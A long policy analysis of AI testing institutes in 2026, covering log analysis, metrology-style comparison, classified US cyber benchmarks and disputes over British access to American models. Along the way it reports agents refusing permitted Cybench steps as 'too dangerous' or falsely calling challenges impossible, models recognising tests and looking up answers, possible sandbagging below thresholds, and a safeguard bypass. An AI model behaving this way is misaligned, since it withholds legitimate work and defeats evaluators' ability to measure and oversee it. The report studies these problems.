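Models can recognise a test from small clues. Long after the release of AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, researchers discovered that its error messages revealed a file path containing the word "benchmark". Joint testing does not solve this problem, because if a model recognises the tests in both London and Washington, the two institutes may get the same misleading result and take their agreement as confirmation.

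### Reading the logs

Evaluators can find many of these problems in the logs, which record what a model did at each step. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, April 2026) sets out a method for doing this. The Network's guide describes it as a joint paper by UK AISI and CAISI. Twelve of the paper's 20 authors worked at UK AISI, one worked at CAISI, and the rest were at universities and other research organisations. The paper is modest evidence that staff at the two institutes kept working together after the United States suspended the wider technology agreement in December 2025.

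The seven steps are to state the purpose of the analysis, organise the logs in a database, read some of them, narrow the question, build a "scanner", validate it, and use the results. A scanner is any automatic tool that searches the logs for a particular behaviour, such as a simple word search or a language model with detailed instructions.

Dubois and colleagues illustrate the method with a Cybench evaluation in which each model attempted all 40 challenges ten times. The scores were unexpectedly low. When the researchers read some transcripts, they found that the agents had declined steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. The researchers first searched the transcripts for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but this missed refusals that were worded differently.

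They then had a language model sort the transcripts into four categories: genuine attempt, partial refusal that still led to progress, indirect refusal, and persistent refusal. It labelled 99 percent of their validation set correctly. While reviewing the results, the researchers noticed that some models gave up and claimed the challenge was impossible, so they added this to the definition of indirect refusal.

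The 99 percent figure is only a rough guide to how well the scanner would work elsewhere, because one of the researchers labelled the validation set directly and the paper is unclear about which model served as the scanner. The example is still useful, because without the transcripts the institute would have mistaken unwillingness for lack of skill. UK AISI gives the same reason for studying transcripts, and worked with the research group Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, a free program for analysing them.

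Another institute can repeat this check only if it can see enough of the log. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) identifies missing context about instructions, actions or outcomes as the most common obstacle. Commercial secrecy and dangerous content may prevent an institute from publishing its transcripts. CAISI recommends that evaluators who cannot publish them at least disclose their settings and how they searched for cheating. This helps other institutes judge how careful the work was, but without the transcripts they cannot look for faults that the first institute missed.

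### What the guide leaves out

The members excluded several kinds of evaluation from the guide, and these include most of the tests that matter for severe risks from frontier models:

- Tests of agents, which can show whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack. A set of exam-style questions about hacking shows only part of that ability.
- Tests of safeguards, which show how easily an ordinary user could get dangerous help from the public version.
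- Propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving a user.
- Human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with a model and with existing help such as an internet search.

The members also left out assessment by specialists, open-ended tests in real-world settings and advice on building new evaluations. UK AISI's own frontier work relies heavily on the excluded methods. In spring 2026, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on simulated multi-step cyberattacks and began working with Microsoft on high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

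The Network's guide also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow every step, get the same score and still disagree about whether it is a reason to delay a release. The American draft goes further, with a section on analysing and reporting results. It also covers agent systems, for which the Network's guide mostly refers readers to other sources.

These omissions give some support to the view that the Network has retreated from safety. But the members had a practical reason to begin with automated tests, because new evaluators are likely to run them first. The members also acknowledged that the omitted areas were important. They plan further guidance with particular attention to agents, which would come closer to covering the most dangerous capabilities.

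### How metrology institutes accept each other's measurements

National metrology institutes, the laboratories that maintain a country's measurement standards, have had a system for accepting each other's results since 1999. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) set out the rules in *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999).

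The system depends on "key comparisons", in which several laboratories measure the same thing, such as a one-kilogram weight. The organisers use the comparison to set a reference value. Each laboratory's "degree of equivalence" is the difference between its result and that value, together with the uncertainty of that difference. Regional organisations run their own comparisons and link them to the worldwide ones through laboratories that take part in both.

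Each laboratory must also have a way to assure the quality of its work. It declares what it can measure and how accurately, and other metrology bodies review the claim before it goes into a public database. BIPM, the international bureau that coordinates the arrangement, describes the approved entries as the arrangement's outcome in *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (CIPM MRA)*. OECD's *BIPM review of the implementation and operation of the CIPM MRA* reports more than 1,700 comparisons and 25,000 entries.

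| Element | Metrology institutes | The Network by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the same object | Key and supplementary comparisons | Three joint exercises, the last in July 2025 |
| Reference value | Yes, with a stated uncertainty | No |
| Quality assurance | A condition of recognition | Advice in the guide |
| Review of each institute's abilities | Yes, before publication | No formal system |
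| Public record | One database of results and abilities | Separate reports, often on anonymous models |
| Disputes | Technical committees, then the CIPM | No published procedure |
| Acceptance of others' results | Yes, for measurements in the database | No commitment |

The metrology arrangement should be acceptable to governments that dislike global regulation. The laboratories' directors sign it with their governments' approval, but it is not a treaty and is not binding in national or international law. Other agencies in the same country need not follow it, and each laboratory remains responsible for its own measurements. The US laboratory, NIST, designed the arrangement's database.

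AI testing faces greater technical obstacles than the metrology institutes did. The institutes could build on shared units such as the kilogram, but cyber capability has no agreed unit. A provider can also alter a model between two tests, and a model's score can rise when someone finds a better prompt, whereas a weight barely changes between laboratories.

The Network's members could still adapt the key comparison to test the institutes themselves. They could choose a downloadable model, fix the questions and settings, and publish how far each institute's result was from the group's. The pilot did something similar with three institutes and revealed differences in their software. Repeating it regularly with all ten would give governments a record of how reliably each institute runs a standard test, though not of how well it can elicit a new model's capabilities.

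## April to August 2026: American testing moves towards national security and secrecy

American officials were preparing a classified test while the Network's members were writing a public guide to testing. The move to classified testing followed Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic at first gave the model only to a limited group of companies and organisations, so that they could look for weaknesses in software.

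### What Mythos Preview could do

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in two ways. The first was "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time.

The second test used UK AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. Mythos Preview completed the corporate network, The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview could not finish the industrial network, Cooling Tower.

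UK AISI later received a newer version of the same model. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about one time in four. But no model had completed Cooling Tower before, and this success came without a new product launch. A government that tests a model once, a few weeks before release, could miss this kind of improvement.

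Neither range had active defenders, so the results do not show how the model would perform against a bank with a security team. UK AISI said it was building ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

UK AISI was also running out of difficult tasks. It estimates a "time horizon" for each model, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The previous November it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends, but UK AISI could not tell by how much because it had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

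These tests only partly explain the alarm in Washington. IAPS's policy paper *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* identifies the model's most significant advance as finding unknown software flaws, which used to be slow and expensive work for skilled people. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that the model found more than 10,000 such flaws, across every major operating system and web browser. The Last Ones is a poor measure of this ability because its designers built a path for the attacker into the network.

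### Civilian testers or intelligence agencies

The administration split into three camps over Mythos Preview. National security officials wanted intelligence agencies to evaluate models like it before release, and the Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. The Commerce Department wanted testing to stay with CAISI. A third group, close to the industry, feared that any regulation would slow American companies down.

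The intelligence agencies were well qualified for the work. They know how foreign governments attack networks and which defences fail, and they can use that knowledge in a test without declassifying it. The National Security Agency (NSA) also had some experience with the model. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) cites an Axios report that the agency was using Mythos Preview, even though the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology.

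According to The Next Web, Commerce officials objected that companies would be less willing to cooperate voluntarily with spy agencies, and that other countries would see the testing as "weaponised". The second objection matters more for cooperation between institutes. An agency that breaks into foreign networks can use the flaws it finds during a test, so allies have reason to wonder whether they will be told about all of them. CAISI could involve intelligence specialists through the TRAINS Taskforce and still deal with foreign institutes as a civilian measurement body.

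### The company agreements of May 2026

CAISI announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a Commerce Department spokesperson as saying that the 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). CAISI therefore had arrangements with five of the leading developers.

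All five arrangements are voluntary. They cover testing before and after release, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. NIST expects the findings to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so a company told of a serious weakness can still release the model unchanged.

NIST announced the agreements but did not publish their full terms. Its summary omits how long CAISI has access before a release and whether a company can stop CAISI from publishing a result. It mentions "information-sharing" but not whether CAISI may share findings with a foreign institute. The last omission matters to UK AISI because the US–UK memorandum of 2024 lets contracts limit what the two institutes share with each other.

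Days later, even the summary disappeared from NIST's website. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, a Reuters story carried by ARY News, reports that the link first produced an error message and then led to CAISI's general page. The Next Web reports that CAISI's staff were ordered to take the page down but weren't told why. NIST had already emailed subscribers a notice of the agreements, and there is no sign that the government cancelled the agreements themselves.

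Microsoft announced an agreement with UK AISI alongside its American one. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the American work as mostly adversarial assessment, or probing a system for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse it. Microsoft and NIST planned to develop shared datasets and procedures for this. The British work covers evaluating high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them, and researching how conversational AI affects people in sensitive situations.

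The British agreement has a broader research programme than the American one, but its public terms on access are vaguer. NIST promised evaluations before release. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes joint work on methods but does not promise such evaluations, although Microsoft wrote in general terms about testing its frontier models with both institutes. Microsoft also planned to work with other institutes through the Network, so the methods developed under the two agreements could reach other countries even if the test results did not.

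### What the June order changed

President Trump was due to sign an order on frontier AI testing on 21 May. He called off the ceremony at the last minute, saying he worried that the order could weaken America's lead in AI. According to The Next Web, the draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate and required developers of the most powerful systems to report to the government.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, gave the leading roles to other agencies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, does not mention CAISI. Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up the testing process within 60 days. They had to consult several White House officials and, through the director of NIST, the commerce secretary.

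The three agencies were to create a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and decide what level of those capabilities would make a model a covered frontier model. Biological and chemical risks do not count, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be covered only if its cyber capabilities also reached that level.

The director of the NSA has the deciding role, but the wording does not make clear what the director decides. The sentence after the one on setting the threshold gives the director "such a determination", which could mean choosing the threshold, applying it to a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy proposal, takes it to mean both. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA,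 but need not consult anyone outside the government.

A developer that chooses to take part can ask whether a model under development is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Those partners may receive a model well before the public does, so the government could see it earlier than news reports implied. The reports often described the period as 30 days before public release. The order sets no minimum period of access.

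The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, aiming to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. In the same order, Trump told CISA to make it easier for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. He also ordered the creation of a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Early access to a dangerous model is more useful if someone can fix the flaws it finds before attackers get a similar model.

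The section on testing ends with the clause ruling out mandatory licensing for the development, publication, release or distribution of new models. A developer that declines to take part faces no penalty under the order. But the clause limits only what that section authorises, and agencies keep their powers under other laws. Later in June, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, to restrict two newer Anthropic models.

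### The request to limit GPT-5.6

Before the new framework existed, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. No American government had previously asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability and wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

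OpenAI agreed, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". He hoped a wider release would follow a couple of weeks later. After a short delay, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July.

The request had no legal force, but OpenAI's choice was arguably not entirely free. The government had just restricted a competitor's models, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted to know that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. Licensing normally requires approval before release, and the administration got a similar result for one model without a published standard that OpenAI could have used to argue its case.

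CAISI played only a peripheral part in the decision, according to Transformer's article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 lists several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, because a developer need not publish everything an institute tells it, but it meant that outsiders could not see what CAISI had contributed.

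### CAISI loses its reports and two directors

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources and identified Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials behind the instruction. The newspaper linked the pause to growing concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to continue testing for the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

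The pause did not last for every subject. On 23 July CAISI and UK AISI published their detailed joint assessment of Kimi K3. NIST reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, scored 24 percent on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome in the test is gaining the ability to run arbitrary code. Kimi K3 never did this, while the most capable models did it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

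CAISI did not name those leading models in its written results. It also left out the tests of Chinese propaganda and censorship that it had published for DeepSeek in 2025. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained about this in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August. Khanna (2026) pointed out that CAISI was supposed to do such research, and publish it where appropriate, under the administration's own AI Action Plan. One joint report on a foreign model's cyber skills therefore falls well short of a return to normal publication.

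In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. The Commerce Department chose Chris Fall to replace him and praised Fall's "scientific leadership". The department's statement, as quoted by The Daily Signal, did not explain the change.

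Fall resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), and an official said the appointment had always been temporary. Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House had forced out both Fall and Burns, but the direct evidence for this is stronger in Burns's case. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting head while the department looked for a permanent one.

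CAISI was also small for the job. Transformer reports that it had about $15 million in funding for the year, while UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. A bill in the House of Representatives would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. This would make the institute harder to sideline, but the bill would not oblige developers or the White House to act on the institute's findings.

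### A finished framework that nobody could read

On 3 August an official said that the administration had completed the voluntary framework, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes the tests as assessments of offensive cyber capabilities and reports that officials were still discussing the next steps. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. The White House could therefore have published the framework and kept the tests secret, but it chose to publish neither.

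OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the framework before officials went over it on 4 August with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that several smaller companies also attended the meeting. However, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that smaller and open-source developers were generally excluded from the discussions. Both can be true if officials invited a few small companies and left out most others.

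More than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under freedom of information law (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had redacted almost everything of interest. By early November, the National Cyber Director's office had declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

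### The argument over secrecy

There are good reasons to keep part of a cyber test secret. Publishing a test built around unrepaired flaws would give attackers a list of targets, and records of successful attempts could serve as instructions. Published questions can also end up in a model's training data. CAISI had already found models looking up answers to public hacking challenges, and UK AISI keeps many of its own tasks private.

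A published threshold creates a different problem, because developers could evade it. If a model were covered once it completed 15 of 20 tasks, a developer that wanted to avoid the delay could train it to do slightly worse on those tasks, or submit a version that completes only 14. A foreign government could also use the threshold to learn which abilities worry American officials most. Developers would have little incentive to cheat in a purely voluntary system, since they could decline to take part. They would have more if the government put pressure on those that declined, which developers might reasonably expect after the GPT-5.6 request.

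These reasons apply mainly to the benchmarks and the threshold, which the administration had already classified. They are much weaker for the framework, because knowing the timetable, the agencies' duties, how company secrets are protected or how to contest a decision would not help anyone break into a network. Forlini could not establish whether the White House was acting for security reasons or wanted to avoid comments from outside experts.

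Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption" and for mistakes that openness could prevent. If officials treated a favoured company more gently than its rivals, outsiders would have no standard by which to prove it. Small developers have a practical complaint, because they cannot prepare for a review when only their larger competitors have read its terms.

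The concern about mistakes has solid support. The Network's 2025 exercise on agents showed that faults in a test can lower a model's score. Even if the NSA's staff are excellent, fewer people can spot such faults in a classified test. The Federation of American Scientists adds that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and applies it, with no outside check.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, made a case for openness that should appeal to the administration. In a letter of 30 June, printed in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argued that published findings help American researchers build on each other's work and help businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. Budd supported the NSA's involvement and wanted it to work with CAISI. He asked the government to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

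### Which parts of a secret test others can use

Other countries cannot adopt a standard they have not seen. If the NSA decides that a model is below its threshold, a Japanese official cannot tell whether the model failed to find serious flaws or ran out of tokens, or whether the test is relevant to Japan's networks. Even if the finding is correct, the official has to take it on trust.

Most of what a foreign institute needs is information about method, which the United States could publish without releasing the tasks.

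| Part of the test | Suitable for publication? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The skill measured and the harm it could lead to | Yes | Others can judge whether the test is relevant |
| Number of tasks and attempts, token limit, tools, state of safeguards | Yes | Scores mean little without these settings |
| Scoring rules and margins of error | Yes, with sensitive examples removed | Others can apply the same rules to their own tasks |
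| Results for a model | Usually | A short delay may be necessary while companies repair flaws |
| Numerical threshold | Perhaps not | A developer could aim just below it |
| Tasks, unrepaired flaws and records of successful attacks | No | They could help an attacker or spoil the test |

The joint report on Kimi K3 largely follows this division. The two institutes published the number of attempts, the token limit, the success counts and the main weaknesses of the simulation, but no working attack. They also combined a public benchmark with a range whose full contents are not public. UK AISI did much the same for Mythos Preview. These reports don't prove that every classified result could be published safely, but they make a blanket pause on CAISI's reports hard to justify.

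CAISI's scoring method also offers a way to connect a secret test with public ones. CAISI combines results from several benchmarks on one scale, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher would solve it about 91 percent of the time. The NSA could run a few well-known models on both its classified tasks and a public benchmark, then publish each model's score on this scale for both. Close agreement would suggest that the public benchmark was a reasonable substitute for the secret test. If the scores diverged, other institutes would at least know that the secret test measured something theirs did not.

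They would still have to trust that the NSA had run its test properly. The Federation of American Scientists suggests having federally funded research centres check this, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. Government officials would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners, which the order does not define. The government could make both changes while keeping its test questions secret.

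Foreign governments may also want their own experts to check the tests. The United States already shares intelligence with Britain, Canada and Australia through the Five Eyes alliance, so it could show their evaluators classified tasks under existing security rules. The Network's other six members are outside the alliance and would need separate arrangements. Without those, they would receive only the conclusions of the American tests, while the alliance members could inspect the tests themselves.

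## June to October 2026: the dispute over British access to unreleased American models

Britain's membership of the Five Eyes alliance did not guarantee its testers access to American models. Between June and October 2026, the US government restricted foreign access twice, first through a legal order covering every foreign national and then through a private request about UK AISI. Officials published neither the request nor its withdrawal, and much of this account therefore relies on newspaper reports quoting unnamed sources.

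### The export-control order of June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems.

On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

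The order is well documented. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes Lutnick's letter, and Anthropic announced the order on the day of the letter. The reasons for the order are less clear. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described their evidence only verbally.

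Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. The company also reported that CAISI had tested the safeguards before and after a repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

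UK AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. The wording of Lutnick's order covered the institute's British staff because they were foreign nationals, and Anthropic mentioned no exemption for allied governments. Downing Street spent several days lobbying for one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites an unnamed source who told the Telegraph that Britain had "zero chance" of special treatment. It also cites officials who expected any relaxation to apply worldwide.

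The officials were largely right. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore some American organisations' access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Lutnick explained that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

Foreign partners still could not use Mythos 5. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Anthropic restored it only to US-based organisations that the federal government had approved. In July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the government also had to approve the partner lists for Project Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak. The White House called participation "voluntary", according to The Next Web's *The White House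 is now deciding who gets access*. An informal approval system had replaced the export controls, and its lack of published terms would make it harder for a foreign government to challenge.

Britain also had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, wrote in July that it was unclear whether Britain would have access to the most advanced AI, and on what terms.

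### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, then reported that UK AISI had not tested it beforehand (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Comparable American organisations did get access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. That claim is doubtful, because Politico reported in 2024 that several companies had not shared their models before release.

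Stan reports that UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1, which had previously been reported only from unnamed sources. Accounts of the reason still rely on such sources. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to add more partners. This suggests that the government had a role, but does not show that officials had asked the company to exclude UK AISI.

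The missing test mattered beyond Glasswing's partners. On the same day, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the general public, which it describes as the same model as Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards. Testing Mythos 5.1 would therefore have helped to show what someone could do with Fable 5.1 after bypassing its extra safeguards.

On 24 September Politico, quoting an unnamed senior American official, reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The companies declined to comment. The date of the request and the length of the American review remain unknown.

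The date of the White House's request would help to explain why Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1. Butcher writes that a White House order prompted the restriction, which would mean that officials had acted by the end of August. If they made the request later, Anthropic decided on its own, perhaps anticipating what the government wanted.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. All three were already public when the request was first reported. If the companies did withhold them, UK AISI lost the chance to report faults before launch but could still test the public versions.

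### A reversal reported by one newspaper

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped its objection. According to Butcher's summary, this followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, relied on the Telegraph's report. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

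The accounts differ slightly on which companies the decision covered. The September reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic, but Butcher lists Google DeepMind as well. He also describes the original request as an order, while most reports say the White House "asked".

The interruption is usually said to have lasted 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days when the Telegraph story appeared, and no one has publicly confirmed that UK AISI received the model afterwards.

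### Which models UK AISI tested

UK AISI continued to test other American models during the dispute. A Cabinet Office spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. OpenAI's safety report for that model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is dated 3 September, two days after the release of Mythos 5.1. It lists UK AISI evaluations of the model's alignment and "monitorability", or how well others can detect its bad behaviour. Anthropic also reported cyber testing by UK AISI in its July safety report on Claude Opus 5, so the June order had not ended their work together.

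| Model | Release in 2026 | UK AISI's testing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Safeguards, before release | Anthropic's statement |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July, after a limited release | Found several vulnerabilities | OpenAI's safety report |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Simulated cyberattacks | Anthropic's safety report |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | None before release | Press reports; de Zoete acknowledged the lack of access |
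| GPT-6 Astra | September | Alignment and monitorability; some testing before release | OpenAI and the Cabinet Office |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly none before release | Unnamed sources |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Simulated cyberattacks, safeguards off | UK AISI |

The last row is the best evidence that access resumed in practice. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and UK AISI reported its results two weeks later. It had tested the model on Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had reviewed its security and planted no route for an attacker. Zero Energy is therefore a better test of whether a model can find unknown weaknesses than The Last Ones, which has a built-in attack path. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra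 succeeded in all 12 attempts.

According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the testers tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which almost certainly required OpenAI's help. The summary doesn't date the tests, so they may have happened before or after the release. No comparable public evidence exists for Anthropic's November models. OpenAI's later conduct therefore partly supports the Telegraph's report, but it is still unclear whether Anthropic resumed sharing its most capable models before release.

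### Why company agreements gave way

An export-control order overrides a voluntary agreement because a promise to a foreign institute does not excuse a company from breaking the law at home. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the June order but complied within hours. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls to keep frontier models from foreigners.

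The September request apparently had no legal force, but the companies knew what the government could do if they refused. Anthropic was particularly exposed because the Pentagon had already declared it a supply chain risk and it still needed the government's cooperation to offer Mythos models to foreign customers. When the June controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models, staff to work alongside official testers, and a large amount of computing power. Refusing the request could have damaged its relationship with the government. Leaving out UK AISI carried no legal penalty, although Anthropic would lose the institute's advice.

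OpenAI had less open conflict with the administration. Axios reported that the company had been working with officials on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic took its models offline. The White House still asked OpenAI to limit the model's release.

According to RUSI's analysis, another weakness is that each company negotiates its terms of access separately, so the government can put pressure on them one at a time. A shared industry standard would not remove that pressure, but might make it easier to resist.

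UK AISI could also ask for more modest terms that a company might keep even under pressure. For example, a developer could promise to tell the institute promptly when it is withholding a model, give the reason if the law allows, and provide access once any American review ends. These terms would not have secured access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch, but the British government would have known whether it needed to negotiate with Anthropic or Washington.

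### The American claim to go first

The American case is strongest for models that can find unknown software flaws. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared such models with partners. Each organisation with access is another place from which someone could steal a model or its findings. The Bletchley plan of 2023 also gave the leading role in testing to the country where a model is developed.

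These arguments justify a head start for American testers, but not a head start of any particular length. If the American review continues until the public launch, British testers cannot report faults early enough for the developer to fix them before release. Britain also needs time to protect its own systems, because attackers can use the model against them from the day it is released. A fixed review period of a week or two would address much of the American concern and still leave time for British testing.

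The senior official told Politico that reviewing every new frontier model first "has been our policy". This fits the public record only if American agencies had finished with the models before UK AISI received them. Anthropic described British and American testers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the same weeks before launch, which suggests that neither country waited for the other. Nobody had announced a strict order of review.

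As Reuters described the October reversal, companies could again share models with UK AISI before release, but the reversal did not settle whether American agencies would test them first. The administration may have kept its main demand, to test first, and given up only the part that prevented British testing before launch.

### Can a British strategy depend on this access?

Keegan McBride, who directs science, technology and AI policy at the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come". He thought any British AI strategy that relied on UK AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious". According to The Next Web, he argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. In that view, a British-led network that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American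 technology from abroad.

The events of late September supported his prediction, but the reversal weakened it. If the White House had decided to end foreign testing, it would have had little reason to back down within weeks. Britain had not dropped its case for regulation in return. The day after the Telegraph's report, Narayan was due to give a speech arguing that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves. This suggests governments can disagree about regulation and still cooperate on tests, at least when a minister has enough influence in Washington.

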